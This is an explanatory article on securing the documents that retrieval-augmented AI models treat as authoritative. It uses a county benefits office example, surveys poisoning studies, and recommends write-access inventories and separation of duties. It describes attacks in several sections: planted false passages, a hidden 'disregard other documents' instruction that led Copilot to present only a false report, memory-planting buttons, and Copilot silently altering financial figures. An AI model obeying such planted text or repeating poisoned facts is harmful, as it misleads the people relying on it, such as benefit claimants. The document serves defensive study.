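# Controlling who can change the documents that AI assistants treat as authoritative

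## How an assistant comes to rely on its documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents, called the corpus, and passes what it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to researchers at Facebook in 2020. A language model on its own has only the text it was trained on, and it can produce fluent but false statements. Retrieval supplies current and local material, including authoritative documents, which are those an organisation has approved as the correct statement on some matter. Anyone who can edit the documents can therefore change the assistant's answers.

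Public bodies now use assistants that answer from a set of documents for questions that affect people's income. In Britain, the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026) announced an assistant that answers from about 80,000 pages of official guidance. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reported that some American states are introducing chatbots for eligibility questions about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, while advocates see little evidence of safeguards. The nonprofit Code for America is building a tool with the AI company Anthropic for caseworkers who handle food benefits. Its source documents include federal regulations, sections of state manuals and policy directives, according to Route Fifty's *Anthropic and nonprofit partner to streamline benefits administration with AI* (2026). *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive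 chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, describes a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles County of a chatbot that draws only on "pre-vetted sources" and cites them, though vetting does not cover later changes to a document.

### One question, step by step

A hypothetical county benefits office has a corpus of 4,000 documents, to which staff make 200 legitimate edits a week. Its assistant answers 2,000 questions a day. For 20 of them, it retrieves a page that gives the monthly income limit for one of the county's programmes, which is $1,500. A resident asks, "I make $1,400 a month. Do I qualify?"

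Most of the work happened before she typed anything. A program cut every document into chunks, short passages that the assistant can search separately. Mu and colleagues explain that chunk size is a compromise, because a long chunk buries its main point and a short one may lose its meaning. If a chunk included the figure $1,500 but not the heading above it, it would be unclear which programme and household size the figure applied to. The developers of GOV.UK Chat deal with this by splitting pages at their headings and keeping the headings with the text. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the British government's published record of the system, reports roughly 700,000 chunks from about 100,000 pages. At that ratio, the county's 4,000 documents would become about 28,000 chunks.

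A second program, the embedding model, then turned each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Chunks and embeddings together form the index. When the resident's question arrives, the same model converts it into a list of the same length, and the software looks for the chunks whose lists point in the most similar direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

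cos(q, c) = (q · c) / (‖q‖ ‖c‖)

In this formula, q is the question's embedding and c is the chunk's. The top of the fraction is found by multiplying the two lists of numbers position by position and adding the products. The bottom is the product of the lists' lengths when each is drawn as an arrow. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If the question is (3, 4) and the income chunk is (4, 3), the similarity is 24 / 25, or 0.96. A chunk about parking permits at (4, −3) scores 0.

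The software keeps the few highest-scoring chunks. Many systems combine this search with ordinary keyword matching, and many then rank the shortlist again. In GOV.UK Chat, the second ranking favors some types of document so that current material ranks higher. The software then puts the question and the remaining chunks into one prompt, and the model answers, "Yes, the limit is $1,500," with a link to the page.

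Suppose somebody changes $1,500 to $1,300. The page is still about income limits, so its embedding hardly changes. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, 2026) gives the example of a policy amended from 30 days to 60, where a question about the policy is almost equally similar to both versions. Cosine similarity measures what a passage is about, which a false figure doesn't change. The software therefore retrieves the page as before, and the model tells the resident that she earns too much.

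Designers generally instruct an assistant to rely on its documents without looking for errors in them. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), for example, describes clear instructions to base answers only on GOV.UK guidance. This is a sensible rule against invention, but it also discourages the model from correcting a bad page with something it learned in training. Even without such a rule, models often defer to documents. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) took questions that models answered correctly unaided and added one genuine but outdated document. GPT-5.5 lost 74 of 83 correct medical answers. Two families of open models, Llama and Qwen, lost 30% and 37% of theirs with no instruction to trust the document, and 66% and 75% with one. Other facts, such as a county's income limit, may never have appeared in a model's training text,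 in which case the model has no knowledge of its own to check the page against.

### What the citation proves

A false answer can carry the same link as a true one. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the model also relied on that document to produce the statement. A citation can be correct but unfaithful because a model may answer from memory and then attach a plausible source. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes this possibility as a misleading facade of credibility.

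Citations often aren't even correct. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared 761,495 citations from ten models that search the web with the pages they cited. Of these citations, 30.6% distorted their source, and 27.1% came from a kind of source unsuited to the subject, such as a personal blog on a medical question. A language model did the scoring, though it agreed well with human annotators on samples. A closed corpus of official pages should largely remove the unsuitable sources, but it doesn't remove the distortions.

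None of these measures tests whether the source is true, and a citation shows at best where the text came from. The answer "$1,300" is correct in the sense just given because the altered page supports it. It is also faithful, and its source is an official page. Developers' own tests can have the same gap. The Government Digital Service defines factual accuracy for GOV.UK Chat as agreement with GOV.UK sources, so an answer that repeated an error from a GOV.UK page would pass.

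The usual advice is to check the link, but few people do so consistently. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American users of AI chatbots. Of these, 14 said they always verify answers, 39 said they never do, and nearly all the rest said they sometimes do. People may also overstate their diligence. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) watched 12 students use nine assistants, and the rates of hovering over or clicking on a reference stayed below 25% for every assistant. That study is very small, but more clicking would not help much here anyway, because the resident who follows the link lands on the altered page and reads $1,300 there.

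### Whom the change harms

The change harms people with monthly incomes above $1,300 and up to $1,500, who qualify but hear from the assistant that they don't. Everyone else still gets the right answer, because a person on $1,100 is under both limits and a person on $1,800 is over both. A spot check with a very low or very high income would therefore find nothing wrong. Some of the people harmed will never apply, so the office will have no refused application from them to review. The page comes up in only 1% of the day's questions, and only some of those 20 people have incomes in the affected range, so there will probably be too few complaints to alert the office.

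Caseworkers do not reliably catch an assistant's mistakes. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits a test on food-benefit rules and showed most of them chatbot suggestions that the researchers had deliberately made right or wrong. On the questions that unaided caseworkers answered best, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds. The experiment also shows why offices want these tools. Unaided caseworkers scored 49% on average, and suggestions that were at least 96% accurate added 27 percentage points. When an assistant is accurate enough to be worth consulting, caseworkers will tend to miss its occasional false answers.

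### Reading, writing and copying

Permission to read a document is separate from permission to edit it, and the security features of AI assistants often concern reading. Microsoft, for instance, states in its documentation that its workplace assistant Copilot shows users only data they have at least permission to view. This protects confidential files but doesn't control who can edit the files that the assistant quotes. In the county office, everyone can read the income page, as they should. Permission to edit is more dangerous, because one person who can edit that page can change the answer for all 20 people a day who depend on it.

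The assistant usually searches a derived copy of the page rather than the page itself. A derived copy is anything made from a source document and stored separately, such as chunks, embeddings, summaries or saved answers. Microsoft describes how Copilot maps an organisation's data into an index of this kind. At GOV.UK, according to DSIT, the publishing system sends a page's content to the search index each time somebody publishes or updates it. A false figure therefore reaches the index as quickly as a correction does.

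The assistant's stored copy can also differ from the source. If somebody with access to the index edits the stored chunk, the assistant answers $1,300 while the official page still reads $1,500, so a resident who clicks the link would see the discrepancy. And if the office corrects the page but a saved answer remains, the assistant keeps repeating a figure that no longer appears in any official document.

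### Four ways a corpus becomes wrong

An attacker can add a false document. A new page headed "Revised income limits" could sit beside the true one and give the figure as $1,300. For this to work, according to Mu and colleagues, the page must rank high enough for the software to retrieve it, and its wording must lead the model to the false answer. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that the attacker needs no access to the model or to the user's question. Deliberately adding or altering text to produce a false answer is usually called poisoning, and experiments have measured how little text it takes.

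An attacker who alters a true document avoids the first of those problems. The income page already ranks high for the right questions and has the office's name on it. One changed digit in an existing page is also harder to spot than a page nobody remembers writing.

An assistant can mistake an outdated document for the current one, even if everything in it was true when it was written. For example, the income limits for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the US food stamp program, change every October. USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) Fiscal Year (FY) 2026 Income Eligibility Standards* gives a gross monthly limit of $1,696 for a one-person household in most of the country. USDA's *SNAP* (2026) lists the limit as $1,729 from October 1, 2026. An assistant that retrieved the older table after that date would wrongly tell a person living alone on $1,710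 a month that she was over the limit.

An assistant can come to rely on outdated documents through carelessness about what goes into the index. *ContextNest* (2026), a proposal for governing the documents that AI systems read, points out that searching a store that includes its whole version history may return superseded text alongside current text. Ranking can make this worse by placing the current text far below the old. In an example from *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026), an engineer asks whether a software flaw is still unpatched. The original warning closely matches the question, but the note announcing the repair uses different words and ranks 420th in a corpus of 2,300 documents, so the assistant wrongly answers that the flaw is still unpatched.

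Dates on documents help less than one would expect. Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same old guidance but dated the question either before or after the guidance lapsed, and the answers changed only modestly. When the text also stated when the guidance stopped applying, the larger models switched to the current answer almost every time.

Finally, an editor with permission to update a page can make an honest mistake, such as typing 1300 for 1500. The assistant then gives the same wrong answer as if an attacker had made the change, and a control that checks only whether the editor had permission will let the change through. The office makes about 10,400 edits a year, so if we assume that one in a thousand puts a wrong figure on a page, editors would add about ten wrong figures a year. Honest mistakes may well be the most common of the four.

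People with write access to a document can add false facts to it, and they can also hide instructions to the model in it, which is a different problem.

### Hashes and signatures

Two tools from cryptography are often used to control documents. The first, a hash, is a short fingerprint that a program computes from the bytes of a file. Changing even one digit changes the fingerprint, so anyone who kept the hash of the approved income page can tell if today's page is different. The hash doesn't show who changed the page or which version is true. The check also depends on the office keeping the hash somewhere safe, because an intruder who can replace both the page and its recorded hash leaves no mismatch to find.

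A digital signature is a code that the signer computes from a file using a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the code was made with that secret key from exactly those bytes. The USDA memorandum with the new SNAP limits has a digital signature dated August 21, 2026. If an official signs a page that states the wrong limit, the signature is still valid. A signature on the page also doesn't automatically cover the chunks in the index, because they are different bytes.

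## How much one writer can change

Researchers measure the power of write access by planting false text in a test corpus and asking the assistant questions about it. The attack success rate is the share of those questions that the assistant answers as the attacker intended. Published rates for a single planted text range from under 10% to 99%, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing the test conditions.

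### Five planted texts among millions

In *PoisonedRAG*, an early and influential experiment of this kind, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) picked 100 factual questions for each of three public collections, which held 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million texts. For each question, they chose a false answer, had a language model write five short texts supporting it, and added them to the collection. Their simulated attacker could not read the collection or query the assistant's model. When that model was Google's PaLM 2, the assistant gave the false answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions, respectively. Rates for seven other models ranged from 88% to 98%.

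The size of the collection gave almost no protection, because the model reads only the few passages that the software retrieves. The software retrieved five passages per question, and the attacker had planted five. Planted texts made up 96% of the retrieved passages in the smallest collection, essentially all of them in the second and 89% in the largest, so the model was usually reading five passages that agreed and were all false. A success rate above 90% under those conditions mostly confirms that models repeat what is in the documents they are given.

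An ordinary corpus rarely contains that many passages supporting the true answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, checked 50 questions from the smallest collection and found that most had fewer than three relevant passages among the five retrieved. Five planted texts would easily outnumber those passages, but they would take more work to write than one, and a colleague would be more likely to notice them.

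Zou and colleagues also tested the effects of high ranking and false claims separately. Texts that repeated the question without making a false claim always ranked at the top but produced the false answer only 3% of the time. False texts with nothing added to improve their ranking took about half the top places in the smallest collection and produced the false answer 69% of the time.

### One planted text

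Zhang and colleagues then limited the attacker to one text per question. They used the same three collections, with 100 questions from each, five retrieved passages and four OpenAI models from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o. A language model judged whether each response contained the false answer. A single text written by the PoisonedRAG method succeeded 52% to 83% of the time. Their CorruptRAG method reached 84% to 98% by presenting the true answer as out of date. This is hard to defend against in a benefits office, where limits change every year and the assistant should prefer the newer figure.

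*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) compared five single-text attacks on eight models. It used only questions that the assistant had answered correctly before the attack, and counted an attack as successful if the exact false answer appeared in the response. The paper's own attack, which names the true answer and argues against it, succeeded 86% to 94% of the time on Mistral-7B, a small open model, but only 31% to 44% on GPT-5.5. CorruptRAG, another of the attacks, still succeeded 69% to 91% of the time on GPT-5.5.

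All five attacks were weaker on average against the four stronger models than against the four cheaper ones. DenialRAG's average fell from 83.5% to 53.2%, but CorruptRAG's fell only from 76.5% to 64.7%. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a strong model can check a flat contradiction against what it learned in training, but can't as easily rule out that a fact has changed since then. Newer models weren't consistently safer. DenialRAG averaged 52.3% on GPT-4o, 69.3% on GPT-5.2 and 39.7% on GPT-5.5.

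Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, planted one document per question and reported success rates of 61% to 91% on four open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. A language model scored the answers, counting as successes only those that had changed to the false answer. These rates probably overstate the power of one document, because the team used three cut-down collections. One held only 115 to 127 genuine passages, in the same index as the planted documents for all 100 questions. On average, 47% of the passages retrieved from it were planted, including some written for other questions. In the largest collection, with 9,139 genuine passages, the rates were 61% to 63%.

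In *InceptionRAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted two passages per question and let the attacker query the target assistant while preparing them. With Gemini-2.0-Flash reading ten passages, the attack succeeded on 88.0% of questions in one collection and 90.3% in another. Neither passage gives the false answer by itself. The model infers it from the two together, so a filter that examines passages one at a time can miss the attack.

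### The same false text in four designs

These experiments all varied the attack or the model. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, kept both fixed and varied the software around the model. The experiment used 921 factual questions, 2.7 million Wikipedia passages, GPT-5-mini in every role and one planted document per question. Korn kept only questions for which the search had already ranked a correct passage in the top ten, so every design had access to correct evidence.

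The plain pipeline retrieves ten passages and answers in one step, as the county's assistant does. The searching agent chooses what to look up and can search again if the results are inadequate. The debate system gives each of the ten passages to a separate copy of the model, has the copies debate, and uses another copy to write the final answer. The recursive reader loads every passage from each article that a broad search turns up, typically about 2,600 passages, and writes code to filter and compare them.

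| Design | Correct with nothing planted | Attack success | Gain from framing | Gain from ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pipeline | 92.0% | 81.9% | 32.2 points | 18.0 points |
| Searching agent | 92.4% | 43.8% | 30.2 points | 4.3 points |
| Debate system | 56.6% | 45.5% | −1.8 points | 19.5 points |
| Recursive reader | 91.5% | 24.4% | 8.2 points | 0.2 points |

The attack success column covers only the questions that each design answered correctly when nothing was planted. Three of the designs have almost the same ordinary accuracy, yet the same kind of planted text misled the plain pipeline more than three times as often as the recursive reader. An office that compared these products on accuracy alone would see no reason to prefer one.

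The last two columns come from a second experiment, over all 921 questions. Korn's main attack used the CorruptRAG method, which helps the text rank high and makes it persuasive. For comparison, Korn planted a plainly written passage that gave the same false answer without CorruptRAG. In the plain pipeline, the CorruptRAG text succeeded on 83.0% of questions and the plainly written one on 32.8%.

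Some of that gap must come from ranking, because the software retrieved the persuasive text almost every time but the plain one for only about 61.5% of questions. To separate the effect of ranking from that of wording, Korn looked at the questions for which the software had retrieved each version in its own run. Only the wording differed on those questions, and the persuasive version still led by 32.2 points. Korn attributed the remaining 18.0 points to ranking. Wording also accounted for most of the gap in the searching agent and nearly all of it in the recursive reader. In the debate system, ranking accounted for the whole gap.

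The plain passage can also reasonably represent an honest mistake or an old leaflet that contradicts the current page. When the software retrieved it, the plain pipeline repeated the false answer on 49.3% of the questions it had previously got right, compared with 14.9% for the searching agent and 16.1% for the recursive reader. Searching more than once therefore seems to help a good deal against ordinary errors, but it helps less against text written to persuade. It also adds a modest delay, with a median response time of 11.0 seconds for the agent and 6.4 for the plain pipeline.

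The designs seldom warned the user of a conflict. Under the persuasive attack, a language model judged that 7.5% of the plain pipeline's responses both gave the right answer and flagged the problem. The highest figure was 21.6%, for the debate system. When Korn compared the judge's labels with human ones, the two agreed on only about half of these cases.

Several limitations make the table unreliable as a ranking of products. The recursive reader had about 2,600 passages to compare with the planted one, while the plain pipeline had nine. Korn couldn't determine how much of the recursive reader's advantage came from the extra reading and how much from the way it compared passages. The recursive reader was also slow, with a median response time of 79.5 seconds. The debate system failed to give a definite answer to 41.4% of questions even with nothing planted, and Korn's version differed from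 the original, so its results are weak evidence about debate in general. GPT-5-mini may also have memorized many of these Wikipedia facts. The attacker did not tailor the planted text to any of the designs, and tailored text might be more effective.

### Altered names, numbers and negations

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) altered passages after the search had found them, which resembles editing a page that already ranks well. A program replaced a name, changed a number or inserted a negation in up to three retrieved passages. A compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B then answered, with instructions to use only the three retrieved passages.

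The fooled rate is the share of previously correct answers that stopped being correct. It was 0.4% with no passage changed, 35.7% with one, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three.

Those figures replace an earlier set that Fasolino found faulty. In the first version, the formula for choosing how many passages to alter could never return zero, so the baseline, which was meant to have no altered passages, contained one. The program also failed to make many of the requested changes, because it could not alter a number in a passage that had none. When asked to alter numbers in all three passages, it succeeded in 6% of attempts. Fasolino now counts the changes actually made, and has withdrawn a claim that replacing names did the most damage. The new measure is much sounder, but the experiment is still small. It used 37 distinct questions, and the 95% confidence interval for three altered passages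 runs from 51.5% to 92.0%.

With all three passages altered, the fooled rate was 72.0%, but that figure includes refusals. The model declined to commit to an answer in 62.9% of runs and repeated a planted value in only 15.2%. Some answers did both.

Numbers may be an exception. When the program changed a number in all three passages, the model repeated a false number every time. There were only about nine such runs, far too few for a reliable rate, but they are the closest match in these experiments to changing $1,500 to $1,300.

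Fasolino's control tests help explain why the model did not fall back on its own knowledge. It answered 83.7% of the questions correctly with no passages, compared with 77.6% with true retrieved passages. When it was given true but irrelevant passages and told to answer only from them, it refused all 147 times, even though it could evidently have answered most of the questions without them.

### Why the rates are hard to compare

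Four of the models were tested against the same attack in more than one of these studies. The table gives the success rates for that attack, the rewritten form of CorruptRAG, with one planted text per question and questions from the same public set.

| Model | Zhurekbay and colleagues | Another study |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 85% (Zhang and colleagues) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 95% (Zhang and colleagues) |
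| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 77% (Lu and colleagues) |
| GPT-5-mini | 83% | 83% (Korn) |

The agreement on GPT-5-mini is reassuring, but the two figures for GPT-4o differ by 41 points. Differences in scoring explain at most part of this gap. When Zhang and colleagues scored one batch of CorruptRAG responses in three ways, they got 93% by looking for the exact words of the false answer, 96% from a language-model judge and 96% from people. For PoisonedRAG, the same three methods gave 58%, 69% and 73%. The two teams also drew their own samples of 100 questions, generated their own planted texts and used different versions of the search model. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap, but the published results don't show which did.

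Searching for the exact words of a false answer can miss responses that rephrase it and count responses that mention it only to reject it. In Korn's plain pipeline, the false answer appeared in about 92% of responses, but only 83.0% gave it as the answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that when the false answer is "no," the scoring program finds those two letters inside "I do not know."

Refusals can change a rate even more. Suppose an assistant used to answer 100 questions correctly, and after an attack it gives the attacker's answer to 20, declines 50 and still gets 30 right. The attack success rate is 20%, but Fasolino's fooled rate, which also counts the refusals, is 70%. A benefits office should want both figures, because a resident who gets no answer may call a caseworker, while one who is confidently told $1,300 may give up. By attack success rate alone, an assistant can look safe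 because it refuses many questions, as Korn's debate system did.

Zhurekbay and colleagues tested only questions that the assistant had answered correctly beforehand, while Zou and colleagues included ones it had got wrong. In Korn's plain pipeline, that choice changed the rate by only about one point, from 83.0% to 81.9%, but it changed the debate system's rate by more than six points.

The county's problem differs from the experiments most in the number of planted texts and the number of true passages beside them, and both numbers matter a great deal.

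### When no true page remains

In most of these experiments, the attacker adds a page and leaves the true pages in place. Lu and colleagues rule out changes to existing documents, and Korn deliberately chose questions for which a true passage was easy to find. The attacker's text therefore has to prevail over text that contradicts it. Someone who edits the county's income page, however, replaces the true figure with the false one. If no other document gives the limit, the model has nothing to compare $1,300 with.

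To measure how much protection true passages give, Zhang and colleagues added five passages supporting the correct answer to each question and raised the number retrieved to ten. The success rate of a single PoisonedRAG text, which plainly states something false, fell from 69% to 14% in one collection, 83% to 1% in another and 69% to 17% in the third. The rate for the rewritten CorruptRAG text, which is designed to discredit competing passages, fell much less, from 95% to 81%, 97% to 74% and 96% to 77%.

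When only one page covers a matter, editing that page removes that defense, so a plain false statement should be enough. The editor doesn't need to argue that $1,500 is out of date or write anything a reader might find odd. The recursive reader's 2,600 passages wouldn't help either if none of them mentioned the income limit.

This is an inference from experiments that added text, and the direct evidence is thinner. Zhurekbay and colleagues gave two small models a planted passage, first alone and then with up to 19 clean passages around it. Llama 3.1 8B gave the false answer 86% of the time with the planted passage alone and 83% with all 19 others. For Mistral-7B, the rates were 87% and 93%. Removing the competing passages appeared to make little difference, but the planted passage was written to argue against the true answer, and that kind of text withstands competition. The test is therefore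 weak evidence about a figure altered without any supporting argument.

Fasolino's runs with all three retrieved passages altered come closer, since the edits were plain and no original passage remained. But they tested only one small model on well-known facts, and the crude substitutions sometimes made passages contradict themselves, which may have prompted some of the refusals. Changing a single digit on a tidy page would not leave that clue. GPT-5.5 also did worse when given outdated medical guidance in the experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, which suggests that one official-looking document can be enough to mislead a much stronger model.

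None of these teams edited the only page on a local matter and then ran a complete assistant over the whole corpus, so there is no reliable percentage for the county's case yet. Planning for a rate near the top of the published range would be reasonable, because the edited page already ranks high, nothing contradicts it, and the true figure was probably not in the model's training data.

The income limit may also appear in a leaflet, a translated page or the instructions on an application form. Changing one copy would then create a conflict, and the assistant would sometimes retrieve a true copy along with the false one. Korn's results for the plain false passage, 49.3% in the plain pipeline and 14.9% with the searching agent, are a better guide to that situation. But outdated figures can survive in scattered copies, so a careful office will try to keep each figure in one place. That makes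 the corpus easier to maintain, but it also gives whoever can edit that page more control over the answer.

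## Finding out who can write, and deciding who should

More people can usually change an assistant's answer than are named as editors of the page it draws on. An effective writer is any person, program or account that can change what the assistant retrieves, whether or not it is listed as an editor. An office has to find its effective writers before it can decide which of them should keep that ability.

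### Tracing the index back to its writers

An inventory works best when it starts at the index and traces documents back to their sources. Staff who start from the official folders will check only the sources they remember, and may miss an old test folder that the assistant still searches.

The first step is to list every store the assistant reads when it answers a question. Besides the index, these may include a separate keyword index, saved answers, memories about users, and systems the assistant queries live. Connectors, which let an outside company's AI application reach an organisation's files, need particular care. Microsoft explains that some connectors fetch a file when a request is made, while others copy it into the outside company's index. That copy has its own administrators, who also belong on the list.

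Staff then sort the chunks by source and by the account that loaded them. The county's roughly 28,000 chunks might come from a few dozen sources. Chunks with no recorded source are worth checking first, because somebody may have loaded them by hand.

Each account that writes to the index belongs to a program. The office needs the names of everyone who can use that account's password or change the program's settings. Someone who can point a synchronisation program at a different folder can change the assistant's answers without editing any documents.

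Finally, staff list everyone who can edit each source. The list names every member of each group, including nested groups, along with anyone who inherits permission from a parent folder and any administrator who could grant themselves access. If a source takes its text from somewhere else, such as a wiki page that displays a spreadsheet, staff repeat the step for that second source. They stop when they reach text that a person types in directly or a website that the office doesn't run.

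| Route into the index | Who can write through it | What an inventory can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronised folder | Everyone with edit permission | Inherited groups and old sharing links |
| Wiki | Often everyone with an account | Shared templates that appear inside many pages |
| Ticket system | Staff, and residents who open tickets | Residents' own words in the indexed text |
| Web crawl | Whoever runs the site or breaks into it | Comment sections and domains with new owners |
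| Manual upload | Everyone who can open the upload screen | Test files that nobody removed |
| Service account | Everyone who has its password or controls its program | Former staff and contractors |
| Vector database | Everyone with a key that permits writing | Keys pasted into shared scripts |
| AI agent | Everyone who can instruct it or supply text it reads | Pages and memories that it saves |

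An attacker can use several of these routes without access to the computer that runs the AI. In *TriFleetRCA*, Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026) built an assistant that diagnoses software failures and consults runbooks, the written procedures that engineers follow when something breaks. In their scenario, the attacker edits a wiki or a shared repository, or gets text into a ticket that a program later indexes.

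The researchers planted a runbook that instructed the model to recommend deleting a whole section of the system. With the filter on incoming documents switched off, the model read the runbook in 20 analyses and never made the recommendation. This result is encouraging but narrow, because they tested one fairly small model and the failure records it was given contradicted the runbook. A model that retrieves only the income page has no comparable evidence to check it against.

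Direct access to the vector database, which stores the chunks and embeddings, gives the broadest control. An engineer with a write key can alter any chunk or pair it with an embedding that doesn't match its text.

### What one shared file could do

*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) showed that an ordinary employee's file could sway Copilot for Microsoft 365, a widely used workplace assistant. The tests used files in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. In the paper's imagined company, a manager writes a true report of rising sales, a saleswoman shares a false report of falling sales, and an executive asks Copilot how sales are going.

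At first, Copilot described and linked to both the genuine and the false report, so the executive could see that they conflicted. When the researchers added a sentence to the false report telling the assistant to disregard other documents, Copilot presented only the false version. The attacker needed no permission over the victim's other files. With 100 to 500 genuine documents on the topic, the answers changed between 74 seconds and just under seven minutes after the false material appeared.

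RoyChowdhury and colleagues published sample answers and delays but no success rate, so their experiment shows that the route existed but not how reliably it worked. The name ConfusedPilot refers to the confused deputy, an old security problem in which somebody with few permissions gets a program with many permissions to act on their behalf.

Microsoft has since added several layers of defence against hidden instructions (Microsoft, 2025). One marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's request, and another looks for known kinds of attack. Microsoft accepts that some instructions may still get through, and tries to limit what they can do. CyberInsider reported that in 2026 the data scientist Håkon Måløy got Copilot to silently alter financial figures in a report. The technique still worked after several attempted fixes, according to TechRadar's *Expert warns this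 dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot*.

Better defences of this kind would not protect the income page, because "$1,300" is not an instruction. A newer feature is more relevant. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that administrators could mark up to 100 SharePoint sites as authoritative, so that Copilot gives their content priority. Microsoft says a change can take up to 72 hours to appear. Users see the label "From your organization" on the results.

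The feature should help with a stray file like the saleswoman's, because the official report would get a ranking boost that the file wouldn't. But Microsoft says in its notice that the feature doesn't change existing permissions, and Office 365 for IT Pros' *SharePoint Online Gets Authoritative Sites* (2026) warns that it won't fix poorly planned ones. If all 600 of the county's staff can edit the official site, marking it as authoritative would rank their edits higher and add a label that encourages residents and caseworkers to trust them. The office should correct the permissions before it applies the label.

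### AI agents as writers

Some AI systems, called agents, can take actions as well as produce text. An agent might draft a page, update a database or save a memory that shapes its later answers, and an assistant can then retrieve any of this material.

People can write through an agent without realising it. Microsoft reported many real attempts to plant lasting recommendations in assistants' memories. In these attacks, a "Summarize with AI" button on a web page opens the reader's assistant with an instruction already filled in. A memory that only one user's assistant consults can mislead only that user, but if an office's staff all share one set of memories, a single click could affect everyone.

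False text can also spread through ordinary use. RoyChowdhury and colleagues describe an employee who saves a false Copilot answer in a new document, which Copilot can retrieve for somebody else. The attacker can then delete the file that the false answer came from. An inventory that records only the new document's author would show an honest employee and not where the false text came from.

An agent becomes a confused deputy when it has more permissions than the person instructing it. One remedy is to give each request only the permissions that the person and the agent have in common:

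allowed actions = person's permissions ∩ agent's permissions

Suppose a caseworker may read and draft pages, while the agent may read, draft and publish them. When the agent acts on the caseworker's request, it may then only read and draft. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) develops a much fuller version of this idea. In the system it describes, an agent that hands work to another can't grant wider permissions than its own, and some actions also need a person's approval. The software intervened on 94.8% of the events that broke a policy, while the agents still completed 86.9% of their tasks. It did not intervene on the other 5% or so, which is a good reason to withhold publishing permission from the agent's account altogether where a page matters enough.

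### Counting the writers of the income page

The county's income page has six named editors. Its folder also inherits a group from the parent folder, and that group gives all 600 staff permission to edit the page. The 600 include the six named editors and everyone else in this example, so the page has 600 effective writers.

Removing the group leaves 54 people: the six editors, three administrators of the synchronisation program, five engineers with a database key and 40 caseworkers who can instruct a writing agent. This total assumes that nobody belongs to two of these sets. If two editors were also caseworkers, the total would be 52.

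The office then changes the agent's account so that it can submit drafts but not publish them. This removes the 40 caseworkers from the count of who can change the documents, leaving 14. It works only if the account lacks permission to publish. If the agent were only instructed not to publish, it would still be able to, and a caseworker or a hidden instruction might get around the rule. The count of 40 could also be too low. If the agent reads residents' emails, any resident might be able to influence what it writes, so limiting it to drafts would protect the documents from more than the 40 caseworkers.

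Having fewer accounts that can edit the documents reduces the chance that somebody steals one. If each account has a probability p of being stolen in a year, and thefts are independent, the chance that at least one of n accounts is stolen that year is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The following table assumes that p is 1%.

| Situation | Effective writers | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited group in place | 600 | 99.8% |
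| Group removed | 54 | 41.9% |
| Agent limited to drafts | 14 | 13.1% |
| Named editors only | 6 | 5.9% |

The 1% figure is invented, and real thefts aren't independent, since one fraudulent email can reach the whole staff. The calculation also treats all accounts as equally dangerous. An engineer with a key can change every chunk in the index, while an editor of the income page may have permission to edit only that page. The office should record both how many people have access and how much each can change. Even so, removing one group that probably nobody meant to give access reduces the risk far more than any other step in the table.

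### Dividing the work

Fourteen people can still change the answer, and each can do it alone. Separation of duties, a principle familiar from accounting, divides a sensitive task so that no one person can complete it.

The author drafts a change to a document. A reviewer compares the draft with its source, such as the memorandum that set the new limit. An approver accepts the change on the office's behalf and answers for it afterwards. An index operator runs the software that loads approved pages but has no permission to alter their text. In a small office, the same person can review and approve a change if someone else drafted it. The software should apply this rule to people rather than accounts, since an editor with two accounts could otherwise approve her own work.

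The six editors can then no longer publish alone. The three synchronisation administrators and the five engineers still can, because the editorial approval rule applies only in the editing screen, which they don't use. The office could give the engineers read-only keys for daily work and release a writing key only when two people agree. It could also require a second person to approve any change to the synchronisation settings.

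Reviewers will miss some errors, and having a second person check an edit takes time, so the office has to decide which edits to check. If a proper check takes 15 minutes, checking all 200 of the week's edits would take 50 hours, more than one full-time job. If only 20 of those edits affect who qualifies for a benefit, how much they receive or when they must apply, checking just those would take five hours.

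Tiers set the amount of checking by the harm an error could do. A change to the income limit would need a separate approver. A change to an internal procedure could go live at once and be checked later in the week, and an editor could update the parking page without a second person checking it. The size of an edit is a poor guide to its tier, because changing the income limit from $1,500 to $1,300 alters only one digit but could do serious harm. The tier setting also needs protection, since someone who can move the income page into the parking tier can avoid the approver.

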